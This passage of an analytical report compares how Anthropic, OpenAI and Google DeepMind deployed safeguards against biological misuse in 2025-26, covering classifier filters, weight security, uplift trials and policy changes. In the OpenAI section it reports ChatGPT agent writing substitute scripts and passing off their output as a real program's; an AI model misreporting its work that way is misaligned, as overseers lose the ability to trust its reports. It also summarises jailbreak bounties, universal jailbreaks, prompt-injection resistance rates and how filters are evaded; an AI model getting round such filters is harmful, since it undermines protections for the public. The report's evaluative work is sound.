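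Anthropic expected a highly effective and publicly known universal jailbreak to exist on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a sixty-day project, an attacker might then have at most six to twelve days of access. Anthropic considered this acceptable because it believed a novice would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months. The access would be much more concerning if an attacker could save up questions and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic recognised this problem and said it could not be confident about how likely people were to get enough help from a short exchange.

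### How much the filters cost

Strong filters are easy to build if the developer accepts losing customers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, of whom about 183 took an active part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 hours of work, no participant had reported a jailbreak that drew out answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product.

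Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version aimed at chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked 95% of attempted jailbreaks, against 14% for a model with safety training alone. These figures are for a different system from the prototype that had held out for 3,000 hours, so that earlier result doesn't show how robust the lighter version is.

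A later public challenge supports the same point. Anthropic set eight questions on chemical weapons, and 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question. Four people answered all eight, after an average of about 50 hours each. Anthropic warned that neither result guaranteed the strength of the filters on Opus 4, which were smaller models tuned to refuse less. In its tests just before release, however, the new filters caught 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from the earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the prototype.

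In May 2025, Anthropic accepted a moderate computing cost and some annoyed customers for a safeguard that mainly benefits strangers, though no US law required it to. Such behaviour is the strongest kind of evidence against the prediction that competition wears away these safeguards first.

The computing power needed to run the classifiers fell quickly afterwards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if a single method of attack got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

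| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers (older design) | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, better filter for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Detector inside the model first, better filter for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

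The newest design saves computation mostly by reusing work the model has already done. A very simple detector reads the internal signals the model produces as it writes, with almost no extra computation. Only the conversations that look suspicious, about one in eighteen, go on to a full classifier. If the older design added roughly the same 23.7% to computation as the version from early 2025, the newest adds less than 1%.

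Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on this newest design and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. With the older design, four attacks had succeeded on all the target questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic. Attackers found few weaknesses in each trial (thirteen in the older design, one in the newest), so the ranking is more reliable than the exact rates.

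A company needs little goodwill to keep a filter that adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model and refuses one request in two thousand. Anthropic's decision to switch the filters on in 2025 is therefore better evidence of how it behaves under pressure than its decision to keep them.

### Guarding the weights

Filters don't stop someone who has a copy of the model, so Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for Opus 4. Most were measures that other careful companies also use. For example, employees' computers would run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code needed extra review.

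Under two-person authorization, an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. Access expires automatically. Taking over a single account should therefore not be enough for an attacker to reach the weights.

Anthropic considered its limits on outbound data more unusual. A model's weights are large, and a thief has to move all of them out. If the secure systems release data only slowly, the theft takes long enough for someone to notice. A hypothetical one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours to move at ten megabytes a second and more than eleven days at one. In its release-day announcement of the protections, Anthropic called these limits preliminary. It did not claim that they already made undetected theft very difficult, but it expected to tighten them until they did.

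Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its staff worked in security or related roles, just within the range it had set. Outsiders can confirm little of this. Anthropic said that outside auditors had reviewed the design of its controls and suggested improvements, but a design review does not show that the controls work day to day.

### The insider exclusion

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy. The security standard had covered theft by the company's own employees, except by what Anthropic (2026), in its public list of versions, calls "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended footnote also excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access to them.

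The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because the definition depends on access rather than skill. The standard no longer required protection against employees whose jobs gave them the right access, even if they had no special talent for theft, although they had the best opportunity to steal. It still listed "internal employees" among the people it protected against, but that now meant only employees without such access, such as someone in the finance department.

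The day after the release, Greenblatt (2025) objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a collection of short forum posts, that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic called the revision minor and recorded it in the policy's public changelog and list of versions. Greenblatt doubted that the change was small, since nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get such access.

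AI Lab Watch added that the exclusion also matters for outsiders, because an attacker who takes over an employee's computer can do much of what that employee can do. A company that is open to theft by many insiders is therefore also open to anyone able to hack one of them. Anthropic claimed to protect its weights against criminal gangs, and listed the takeover of employees' devices among the attacks it had prepared for. Defences that hold against a gang controlling a trusted employee's laptop should also stop most dishonest employees, so if Anthropic needed the exclusion, its defences against gangs deserve more doubt.

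The narrower promise is partly defensible because a dishonest employee can do things that a hacker cannot, such as talk a colleague into approving a request, and is therefore much harder to defend against. Two-person authorization also hinders the people the footnote excludes, and Anthropic committed to strengthening its protections against them later. Actual security may therefore have stayed the same, or even improved, in the week Anthropic narrowed its promise.

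Anthropic did narrow its promise, though, so it fails the check on lowered standards here. AI Lab Watch presumed that the company could not meet the old wording. The timing makes that plausible, but no published document establishes it, and there is no sign that a particular rival's release prompted the change. The record does support the conclusion that Anthropic chose to make the rule easier to meet when it was about to be bound by it for the first time.

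The new wording soon raised another dispute. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, pointed to people who work at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the cloud providers that run Anthropic's models. They are not Anthropic's "insiders" in the ordinary sense of the word, so the exclusion does not cover them, and the policy lists corporate espionage as a threat it guards against. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders, but it has not published evidence that would let an outsider judge whether those controls would stop a determined executive at a cloud company.

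### The promise to define ASL-4

The other complaint concerns the first version of the policy, from September 2023, in which Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The idea was that a company should know what the next level of danger looks like, and how it would respond, before reaching the current one. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, argued on the day of the release that Anthropic had abandoned this promise, because it was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model while its current policy did not define ASL-4.

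Anthropic first replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. An October 2024 revision had redefined each ASL as a set of protections rather than a class of model. After Lovely published his article, the company added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

The text of version 2.2 supports part of each side's case. It defines CBRN-4, the degree of help to state weapons programmes at which Anthropic expected to need ASL-4. Anthropic added that definition in March 2025, before it released Opus 4. But it left further information about the ASL-4 protections to "a future update", and said little about security except that ASL-4 would guard against theft by states. Lovely also noted that the 2023 promise had included "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to ASL-4, and that the current policy did not contain them in the detail Anthropic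 had promised.

Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May 2025, which only required it to describe the protections for a threshold as soon as it could, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold. One might even argue that the 2023 promise was not yet due, since Anthropic had never established that Opus 4 was at ASL-3 under the old definition. But this defence is rather lawyerly, because the point of the promise was to have the next plan ready, and in May 2025 Anthropic had defined a threshold but had no plan for it.

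The practical damage was smaller than that of the insider exclusion, because Anthropic knew where the ASL-4 threshold lay and could therefore decide whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4. In the discussion under his article, Lovely himself called the change to the security standard the more significant retreat.

His broader complaint was about how Anthropic can drop its promises. Anthropic's main list of versions did not mention that the 2023 commitment had been removed, and readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find out. Anthropic objected that it could not rewrite the policy at will, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose each change and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure may well prevent careless changes, but it gives outsiders no say, and everyone who can approve a weaker promise belongs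 to the company or to a body it created.

### What the protections covered, then and later

Opus 4's safeguards covered the products it was offered through well, but the range of weapons less well. Anthropic stated that the same real-time classifiers ran wherever customers used the model, including on other companies' clouds, though offline monitoring and rapid response differed somewhat between platforms. An attacker should therefore not have been able to avoid the filters by buying Opus 4 from a cloud provider. Anthropic kept the supporting documents confidential.

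The classifiers, Anthropic's best filter, at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold and the standard it had activated also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company was considering whether to extend them. It had reasons to begin with biology, where it saw the gravest consequences and had done most of its own testing. For chemical weapons it had some other safeguards and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes, and for nuclear and radiological risks it worked with the US Department of Energy.

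The other gap was Sonnet 4, a weaker model that did not require the filters. An attacker who found them too troublesome on Opus 4 could switch to Sonnet 4. How much this mattered depends on whether Anthropic was right about Sonnet 4. Anthropic's uplift trial suggests that the attacker would have lost about half the help, since Sonnet 4 gave a gain of 17 percentage points over the internet alone, compared with 38 for Opus 4.

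Anthropic had said that it might remove the new protections if further tests cleared Opus 4, but evidence from the following months suggests that it kept them. In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and AI Lab Watch listed both models as ones whose safety depended on their safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* again included tests to rule out the need for ASL-4. By January 2026 the company had built the new filter design that used the least compute around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Sonnet line, which Anthropic had left at the lower level in May, therefore had its own classifiers within a year.

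Anthropic changed its classification in 2026. It rewrote its policy in February, and in May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, uses thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2, of which CB-2 concerns novel weapons. The old ASL-3 label is therefore a poor guide to how well Anthropic protects its newer models. Checking whether one of them is as well guarded as Opus 4 was requires comparing the filters and security controls directly, and Anthropic withholds much of the detail on both.

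## How did OpenAI treat its agent products?

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as filling in web forms or running code, as well as answering questions. OpenAI offered three in 2025. Operator used a web browser, deep research read many web pages and wrote reports, and ChatGPT agent combined the two and could also run code.

ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI treated as High capability in biology, and the company had multiple filters running when it launched the agent on 17 July. Its record is weaker on o3, an earlier model that it kept below the High level even though o3 did about as well as the agent on most biology tests. OpenAI also published very little about the security of its model weights.

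### From Low to High in six months

In January, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) rated Operator Low, the bottom of a four-step scale, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Operator ran on a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already rated Low, so the company tested only what the browser added. Operator succeeded 1% of the time on biology tasks that required online tools, partly because it misread long DNA sequences in screenshots.

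Deep research ran on an early version of o3 and was more capable. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated it Medium risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices too, which would make them High, and expected them to reach that level soon.

OpenAI published the deep research card on 25 February. Its wording implies that subscribers on the Pro plan already had the tool, so they got it before outsiders could read its rating. However, OpenAI reported that it had completed safety tests and internal reviews before the Pro launch and did more before the wider release.

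The full o3 followed in April. In May, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would also move Operator to o3, but that the version for software developers would stay on GPT-4o. It gave no new biology rating for Operator.

On 18 June OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would reach High. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company promised not to release such a model until it was confident it had reduced the risks enough. It accepted that this could mean delaying a launch, limiting who could use the model or turning features off, "even if it disappoints users".

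Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the news site Axios that he wanted the filters to be nearly perfect, and that neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). He also wanted people ready to act quickly on whatever the automated systems missed.

| Date in 2025 | Product | Biological rating |
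|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Operator, on GPT-4o | Low |
| 25 February (card) | Deep research | Medium, "on the cusp" of High |
| April | o3 | Below High |
| 23 May | Operator, on o3 | No separate rating announced |
| 17 July | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution |
| 7 August | GPT-5's main reasoning model | High, as a precaution |

### Small steps that add up

In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still gave the agent the High rating because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and the agent was somewhat better. OpenAI argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together push a model past the threshold.

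Suppose, for example, that a company compares each new model only with the previous one and investigates only gains of more than 10%. Ten releases that each improve by 5% would never lead to an investigation, although the last model would be 63% better than the one the company started with.

Anthropic had similarly activated safeguards as a precaution for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Its policy required this in cases of doubt, but OpenAI described its own caution as a choice, so OpenAI is freer to decide differently for another model.

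Some biosecurity specialists praised the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran, a consultant to the biosecurity programme of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, presented it as a practice for other developers to copy.

OpenAI had also made caution easier by starting early. By July it had worked on biological safeguards for more than a year and had put early versions on o3 and other models, which let it improve its filters and fix problems in its human review before it had to rely on them for a High launch. Anthropic gained the same advantage from its own early start.

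### What the agent could do

The clearest sign of a new ability came from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Eight of its staff tested a "helpful-only" version of the agent, which lacks the public version's refusals. They gave it ten questions from World-Class Biology, a test of expertise that few scientists have. The agent answered four correctly, whereas o3 had averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

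SecureBio chose these ten questions because o3 usually got them wrong and because they depended on searching the scientific literature, which is the agent's strength. The result therefore suggests that the agent was better at finding scattered information, not that it knew nearly three times as much biology. The higher score may also be partly luck. If the agent had only o3's 15% chance on each question, it would still get four or more right about one time in twenty.

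On SecureBio's virology questions, the agent did about as well as o3 and failed the hard ones that o3 also fails. It scored lower than o3 on two other tests, but those scores are hard to interpret because the product's behaviour seems to have changed during testing. It began to answer after about 15 seconds instead of working through long searches.

The agent also had mixed results on practical computer tasks. It designed DNA fragments almost perfectly and partly succeeded at a simulated task about obtaining a pathogen. When it could not install a program for designing proteins, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's.

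OpenAI separately asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It came close to a specialist on knowledge questions but was less reliable at carrying out tasks with tools.

The experts thought the agent could help people substantially, perhaps by cutting days of research to minutes. They expected it to help most with graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

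The people who seemed to gain most were therefore somewhat more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High. This supports OpenAI's statement that it lacked definitive evidence. It also helps explain why the company designed its safeguards to stop experts from getting help with known threats, a case the High threshold did not cover.

### The novice quiz

OpenAI also tested whether beginners could get dangerous help from the agent. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. After at least a day of practice with the agent, each person took two 60-minute quizzes, one using only search engines and similar resources and the other also using ChatGPT agent. The questions concerned abrin, a plant toxin, and anthrax.

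| Topic | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The study had only enough participants to detect a large effect, which OpenAI set at 0.6 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.) OpenAI tested whether the improvement was larger than this and found no sign that it was (p = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax). P-values this high are moderate evidence that any improvement was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations.

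A smaller improvement is still possible. If the groups are independent, the published margins allow anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15 on abrin, and from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 11 on anthrax.

The quiz is also a poor measure of how much information the underlying model could provide, because participants used a pre-release version of the product rather than the helpful-only model. Its results are not comparable to those of Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, because that trial used a model without safeguards.

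OpenAI cited the quiz result as evidence that people were unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge piece by piece across many sessions. A one-hour quiz cannot test that, and OpenAI itself expected a real attacker to need weeks or months.

### How the protections work

OpenAI sorted biological content into three classes. The first is help with weapons that has hardly any legitimate use. The second, "high risk dual use", is detailed help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying an organism that can reproduce. Such help could be useful to a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. The third is general scientific explanation, which users are allowed to receive.

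A request for dangerous help then meets these protections in order:

1. **Refusal training.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on high-risk dual-use topics.
2. **A topic classifier.** A small, fast model checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the system passes it on to a stronger model.
3. **A reasoning monitor.** This second model works out which class the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. Together, the two form a classifier guard that covers the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.
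4. **Account bans.** Automated systems and human reviewers look for people who are trying to make a biological threat. OpenAI can ban them and, in extreme cases, tell the police.
5. **Patching.** Staff look for new jailbreaks on social media and in live traffic, and selected researchers can report universal jailbreaks through a bug bounty. OpenAI then repairs the filters or retrains the model.

The two-stage filter saves compute because the compute-intensive monitor runs only on conversations about biology. Anthropic described a similar saving in its 2026 filter designs.

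Bans may be the weakest of these protections. OpenAI tested the process on two days of traffic from its own testers, and reviewers banned every active tester's account. OpenAI also reported, but did not describe, measures against people who return under another account. In *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch still expected real attackers to get around bans by using several accounts.

OpenAI also planned to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version, which would answer dual-use questions in detail but still block help with weapons. The filters would then hinder honest biologists less, but OpenAI recognised that safety would depend partly on how well those customers guarded their access.

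### Tests before the launch

OpenAI tested the model and each filter separately. In the table, "recall" is the share of relevant content that a filter catches, and "precision" is the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Protection and test set | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusal training, prompts by expert attackers | 0.879 safe responses (o4-mini, an earlier model: 0.779) |
| Refusal training, risky prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 safe responses (o4-mini: 0.905) |
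| Topic classifier, sample resembling real traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor, deliberately hard cases | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

About a third of what the monitor flagged in its test was acceptable content. OpenAI deliberately chose to block some harmless answers to customers rather than miss dangerous ones.

A rough calculation suggests that about one in 42 of the hardest prompts would get an unsafe answer past the safeguards, which falls short of Heidecke's standard. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently and that each performs as it did in its own test. The model would then answer 12.1% of the expert attackers' prompts unsafely, and the two filters together would catch about 80% of those answers (0.960 × 0.838), leaving unsafe answers to about 2.4% of the prompts. This is not an estimate of failures in use, because real layers do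 not fail independently and ordinary traffic contains far fewer difficult prompts, but it does explain why OpenAI also needed bans and patching.

Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety then attacked the whole system. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI responded to each of the 16 by changing the filters or the product, or decided on review that the content was allowed. Testers submitted only the conversations they thought worth reporting, so 16 out of 179 is not the success rate of their attacks.

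FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the agent. It found three weaknesses that got past some layers of protection but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, so a failure in that monitoring could undo much of the safeguards' effect. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

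The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found more serious problems. Over four rounds of testing, it identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. It had help that an ordinary attacker would lack, including the text of OpenAI's policy and the monitors' written reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would give the Institute the updated system for more testing. Transformer, in *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, called this the first case it knew of in which a government body had directly helped make a model safer.

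The patches fixed seven known universal jailbreaks, but AI Lab Watch pointed out that outsiders still had little idea how hard the next one would be to find. OpenAI accepted that someone might discover another after launch. It considered this risk small enough because it expected that finding one would be difficult and that it would catch and fix any that became public.

OpenAI kept its June promise on timing, at least for misuse of the product. At launch, the filters covered all of the agent's traffic, and the company had fixed the faults its testers reported. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

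### Protections for customers on the same product

ChatGPT agent's protections for customers, as distinct from strangers, were weaker than those of the o3 version of Operator on two measures and stronger on a third. An agent that reads web pages can come across hidden instructions to send the user's private data to someone else. In OpenAI's hardest test of this, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of attempts, compared with 75% for Operator. It also refused fewer high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts (89% against 98%), but was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page (95% against 89%).

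These tests cover only the model, and OpenAI added other protections for customers, such as switching off the agent's memory of earlier chats. Even so, the biological safeguards clearly became stronger with this launch, while some customer protections became stronger and others weaker. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the prediction that third-party protections erode first.

OpenAI also had an excuse to do less. Transformer reported that xAI had released Grok 4 a week earlier without publishing any safety information. SecureBio's tests later put Grok 4 in the same range as o3 in biology. Under the keep-or-drop rule, a capable rival without protections is a reason to spend less on filters, but OpenAI kept them.

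### The dispute over o3

ChatGPT agent's results raise the question of whether o3, which had been on sale since April, could already meaningfully help a novice. AI Lab Watch noted that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and objected that OpenAI had never explained why such a model would not provide meaningful help.

The objection became stronger in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treated gpt-5-thinking, the system's main reasoning model, as High capability, even though SecureBio found it about as capable as o3.

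| SecureBio test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | n/a |

In June, OpenAI said that o3 remained below High and already had an initial version of the new protections. In August, it said that gpt-5-thinking was still only on the cusp of High, and that it had given the model that rating mainly to prepare for later updates, which might be more capable.

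That explanation is reasonable for GPT-5, but it does not address the objection about o3. Although OpenAI could not show that gpt-5-thinking had crossed the threshold, it also did not establish that o3, which had nearly the same scores, was safely below it. Under Anthropic's rule, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, o3 would probably have needed the stronger protections in April.

The early protections on o3 reduced the practical damage. In the August comparison, o3's training produced safe responses to 82.9% of the expert attackers' prompts, compared with 87.9% for ChatGPT agent. The gap was wider on risky prompts resembling real traffic, where o3 failed 10.1% of the time, about three times as often as ChatGPT agent (3.1%).

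OpenAI therefore acknowledged the threshold in time for ChatGPT agent, but probably three months late if o3 had already reached it. OpenAI first used the High rating when its filters were ready, though no published document shows that it waited for that reason.

Whether OpenAI also lowered its standard depends mostly on the new framework it adopted in April. It described the High threshold in nearly the same terms from June to August, so it made no late change like the one Anthropic made to its security standard.

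### What OpenAI disclosed about theft

A High rating also requires stronger security for the model's weights. The ChatGPT agent card covers this in one paragraph, which lists access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outbound data, monitoring, and internal teams that look for intruders and dishonest employees.

AI Lab Watch called the paragraph vacuous. It thought OpenAI probably believed it was meeting its High security standard, but found no clear claim that it was. OpenAI wrote only that it had activated the "associated safeguards", which might not include security. AI Lab Watch also considered the standard so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

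OpenAI explained in the card that it released only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report because the full report contains details that could help attackers. This is a fair reason to keep the design of particular controls secret, but it does not explain why OpenAI could not state whether it had met its own standard, since that would not help a thief. Three weeks later, the GPT-5 card repeated the paragraph almost word for word.

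Anthropic published much more in May, including the number of new controls and which insiders its standard did not cover, and critics used those details against it. OpenAI faced less detailed criticism on security partly because it had disclosed less. OpenAI's weights may be as well protected as Anthropic's, but outsiders cannot confirm from the public record that its security was in place at launch.

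### Which models had the monitors

The filters ran on all ChatGPT agent traffic. GPT-5 was harder to cover because it is a family of models. In ChatGPT, a router sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking. Smaller "mini" versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. Developers can also pay for direct access to gpt-5-thinking, its mini version and an even smaller "nano" version.

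According to OpenAI, the biological monitors covered gpt-5-thinking, including its more powerful "pro" setting, and gpt-5-thinking-mini. This was more than the High rating required, because OpenAI had named only gpt-5-thinking as High. The description does not mention gpt-5-main, its mini version or the nano model. In June, OpenAI had claimed monitors "across all product surfaces with frontier models". The two statements are consistent only if OpenAI did not count those three as frontier models.

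OpenAI's reasoning resembles Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4, which was that a weaker model does not need the same protection. OpenAI described gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, which it had rated Low for biological risk. All the GPT-5 models also received new safety training that teaches them to give a safe, general answer where a model might once have refused outright or explained too much.

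The argument works if the cheaper models are well below the threshold, though GPT-4o's results make this a little less certain. In July, OpenAI reported that even GPT-4o scored above the human average of 40% on a set of 350 virology questions. Such knowledge is only one part of making a weapon, so the result does not show that gpt-5-main needed the monitors. But it does make an older model's low rating weak evidence for leaving the monitors off.

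GPT-5 was also the first model rated High that OpenAI sold through its API, which businesses use to build their own products. OpenAI often cannot tell who is using those products, so it introduced a label, optional at first, that businesses could use to distinguish their users. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend the label and could cut off a business that declined. It also screened the traffic of customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their data.

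The protections were less settled at GPT-5's launch than they had been in July. OpenAI reused the agent's monitors without retesting them for GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card on release day. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have set off many alerts and eventually lost their account. The monitors could not cover gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released the same month, when people ran them on their own computers.

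OpenAI's current models probably also belong at High in biology, though this is an inference from the 2025 ratings. The company expected later versions of gpt-5-thinking to be more capable, so it would need a strong reason to rate newer models lower. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for research in biology, drug discovery and medicine, which OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes as a frontier model. A filter that allows only general answers on dual-use topics would block much of what customers are paying for in a model made to help biologists.

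## What did Google DeepMind, xAI and the open-weight developers do?

Google DeepMind launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 with extra safeguards against biological misuse, but disclosed little about how well they worked. xAI released Grok 4 in July without meaningful filters and announced them six weeks later.

Developers of open-weight models had a harder problem, because the filters and account bans on their servers don't apply to a model that someone has downloaded. OpenAI tested how dangerous malicious users could make its open-weight model gpt-oss. Meta reported testing Llama 4 but gave no results. An outside review found no mention of biological tests by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers.

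### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published one.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card left coverage of dangerous capabilities to separate reports, "including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, it dropped that promise from the introduction.

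*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, a later Fortune article (Nolan, 2025), describes two pledges by Google that bear on this delay. At the White House in July 2023, leading developers promised a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. At Seoul in 2024, they promised to disclose what their models could do, which uses were inappropriate and how they had assessed the risks. Fortune called the missing card an apparent violation of Google's promises.

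A report on a model's dangers is most useful before the public gets the model. Neither pledge, as Nolan describes it, had a deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still honoured them. Google offered 2.5 Pro as a "preview" and put off its detailed technical report until the 2.5 series became generally available, which let Google decide when the report was due.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's eventual findings placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below the company's alert threshold for CBRN risks. The lapse was therefore in disclosure, and there is no sign that Google skipped a safeguard its framework required. But for at least three weeks, outsiders had no evidence that the model was safe beyond Google's own assurance.

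### Deep Think at the alert threshold

Google DeepMind tests its models against an alert threshold, which should warn the company that a model is approaching a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold. Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses at once, reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) left open whether the model had also reached the critical level.

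Google based its judgement mainly on the views of fifteen experts, eight internal and seven external, who worked through what an attacker with few resources would need. They estimated how much the model would raise such a person's chance of success and how much time it would save. They differed on the chance of success without the model, but thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google published none of their estimates, so readers cannot compare them with the results of Anthropic's uplift trial.

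The other evidence was mixed. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google reported. Its longer answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently get past all the difficult steps. Outside testers found some usable technical help, along with errors that only an expert would notice. A novice would probably miss those errors, which limits how much the model could help the people Google's threshold describes.

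Google chose to treat the doubt as a reason for caution and launched the model with these measures:

- **Blocking.** Interventions in the model and the surrounding system should stop dangerous answers, and limits on use slow down anyone trying to collect many of them.
- **Monitoring.** An automated system reviews past conversations and passes suspicious ones to people, including CBRN specialists.
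- **Account enforcement.** Google can disable the accounts of people who seriously misuse the model.
- **Attack testing.** Staff keep looking for jailbreaks, both universal ones and ones that work only on particular questions.

Google also wrote an internal safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make a system safe enough to release. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. Outsiders have been unable to check the conclusion because Google did not disclose the rate of successful attacks, the number of jailbreaks or the share of dangerous requests blocked. AI Lab Watch noted that the company did not even say that it used classifiers to block bad outputs. Some secrecy about threat models is reasonable, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both published test results without giving attackers usable instructions.

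The measures may have made Deep Think less appealing to Google's customers. It sometimes refused harmless requests, and it scored 9.9 percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on an automated test of following instructions while staying safe. That test covers safety in general, so the lower score may have little to do with biology.

Google reported that it already met RAND's security level 2. It said its framework "required" this level for the threshold, although the framework had only recommended it. AI Lab Watch found Google's claim to meet the level entirely credible but considered the level too low, because criminals who stole the weights could publish them.

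Google passes the check on timing for Deep Think, because it acknowledged the risk and had safeguards in place at launch. It also kept the same version of its framework from February to September 2025, so it did not loosen the rule just before the model had to meet it. However, that version already made Google's adherence depend partly on what other companies did. Coverage is less certain, because Google announced the additional measures only for Deep Think. An attacker could instead use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a weaker model that AI Lab Watch thought Google had never shown to be safe.

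Google was the third developer in about ten weeks to activate biological safeguards as a precaution, after Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI and Google may have followed Anthropic's lead, which would count against the prediction that competition erodes such safeguards. Alternatively, the three companies' models may just have reached similar abilities at about the same time.

Google reported more regularly afterwards. It revised its framework in September and published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) as a separate document in November. Google DeepMind continued this reporting in February 2026 with a model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026).

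### Grok 4 without a safety report

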